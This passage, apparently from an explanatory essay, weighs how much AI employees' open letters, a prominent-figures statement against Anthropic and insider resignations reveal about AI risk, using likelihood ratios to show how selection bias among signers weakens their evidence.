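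Most of the signers seem to have risked little. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June. Its chief executive also signed the letter. OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. An employee who publicly agrees with her chief executive takes little career risk. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, or 24 per cent, chose to remain anonymous. Some may value their privacy, but others probably thought that signing openly could harm them, which makes the 867 public names a little more informative.

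The signers also asked for less than the protesters do. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that they also disagreed with one another. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, while David Clyde of OpenAI was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. A picketer can therefore tell passers-by that a thousand AI employees share her worry, but not that they support the remedy she is asking for.

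The most useful evidence was in the comments that 70 of the signers added. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the initial training of Anthropic's models, wrote that the models do more of the work every month and that this had significantly sped up progress. His colleague Alex Cloud had written his own code a year earlier and now only gave Claude instructions. Both were describing, from inside a laboratory, the process that Elliot Callender was fasting about. Such comments can change what a careful reader thinks about recursive self-improvement, while a signature alone shows only that somebody who may have seen such things is worried.

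The letter may have informed the employees as well as the public, releasing some of the information Lohmann described as trapped. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the various companies and in China see that the others also want to slow down. Coxon signed the letter six weeks before he resigned.

### Famous names

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, announced a statement calling for curbs on Anthropic's political influence and condemning its "reckless bid for technological dominance". The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the writer Rutger Bregman, Nobel laureates, winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and co-founders of the AI companies xAI and Hugging Face.

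Famous people risk some of their reputation when they sign a statement like this, but they don't give up a job or shares in the company they are criticising. A co-founder of xAI, which competes with Anthropic, might even gain if the statement hurt Anthropic. Most of the signers had no obvious access to Anthropic's systems. The institute's case rested on public documents, such as the company's share prospectus, and on an outside assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The statement is therefore better evidence that concern has spread among prominent people than that the danger is real. It also combined a complaint about political power with one about self-improving AI, so it is hard to tell which persuaded any particular signer.

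### Insiders choose themselves too

Like thirty picketers drawn from the public, Coxon and the letter's signers are not a random sample of the group they come from, AI researchers. People who already feared AI may have joined these companies to make it safer, especially Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution. If so, their alarm may predate anything they saw at work. Almost half of the letter's first signers came from Anthropic, and 17 per cent came from Google, a far larger company. Whom each company hires, or whether its boss had signed, could explain that difference as easily as what the staff knew.

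In the earlier example, a sincere warning from an engineer who had seen test results had a likelihood ratio of 6 (30 per cent ÷ 5 per cent). Now suppose that a fifth of the engineers were alarmed before they arrived and would stay alarmed whatever they saw, and that the old percentages apply only to the rest. The ratio becomes

(0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.44 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.8

which is barely better than the 1.5 for a sincere member of the public. Most of the advantage of inside knowledge has gone, even though four fifths of the engineers still respond to the evidence.

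Selection can also work in the other direction, because someone who is terrified of AI may refuse to work on it. People who do work on it usually own shares that give them a reason to think everything will be fine. Alarm among them would be more surprising, and so more informative, than the same alarm among outsiders. Without knowing what employees believed when they were hired, an official can't say which bias is larger.

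A reporter who interviews a whistleblower can and should ask when the worry began, because an engineer who was relaxed about AI when she joined and became frightened by what she saw still provides the full ratio of 6. For the workforce as a whole, as for the public, the remedy is a random survey. A confidential survey of a few hundred employees, chosen at random from each company, would include those who are not worried and show how many there are, which letters and resignations can't do.
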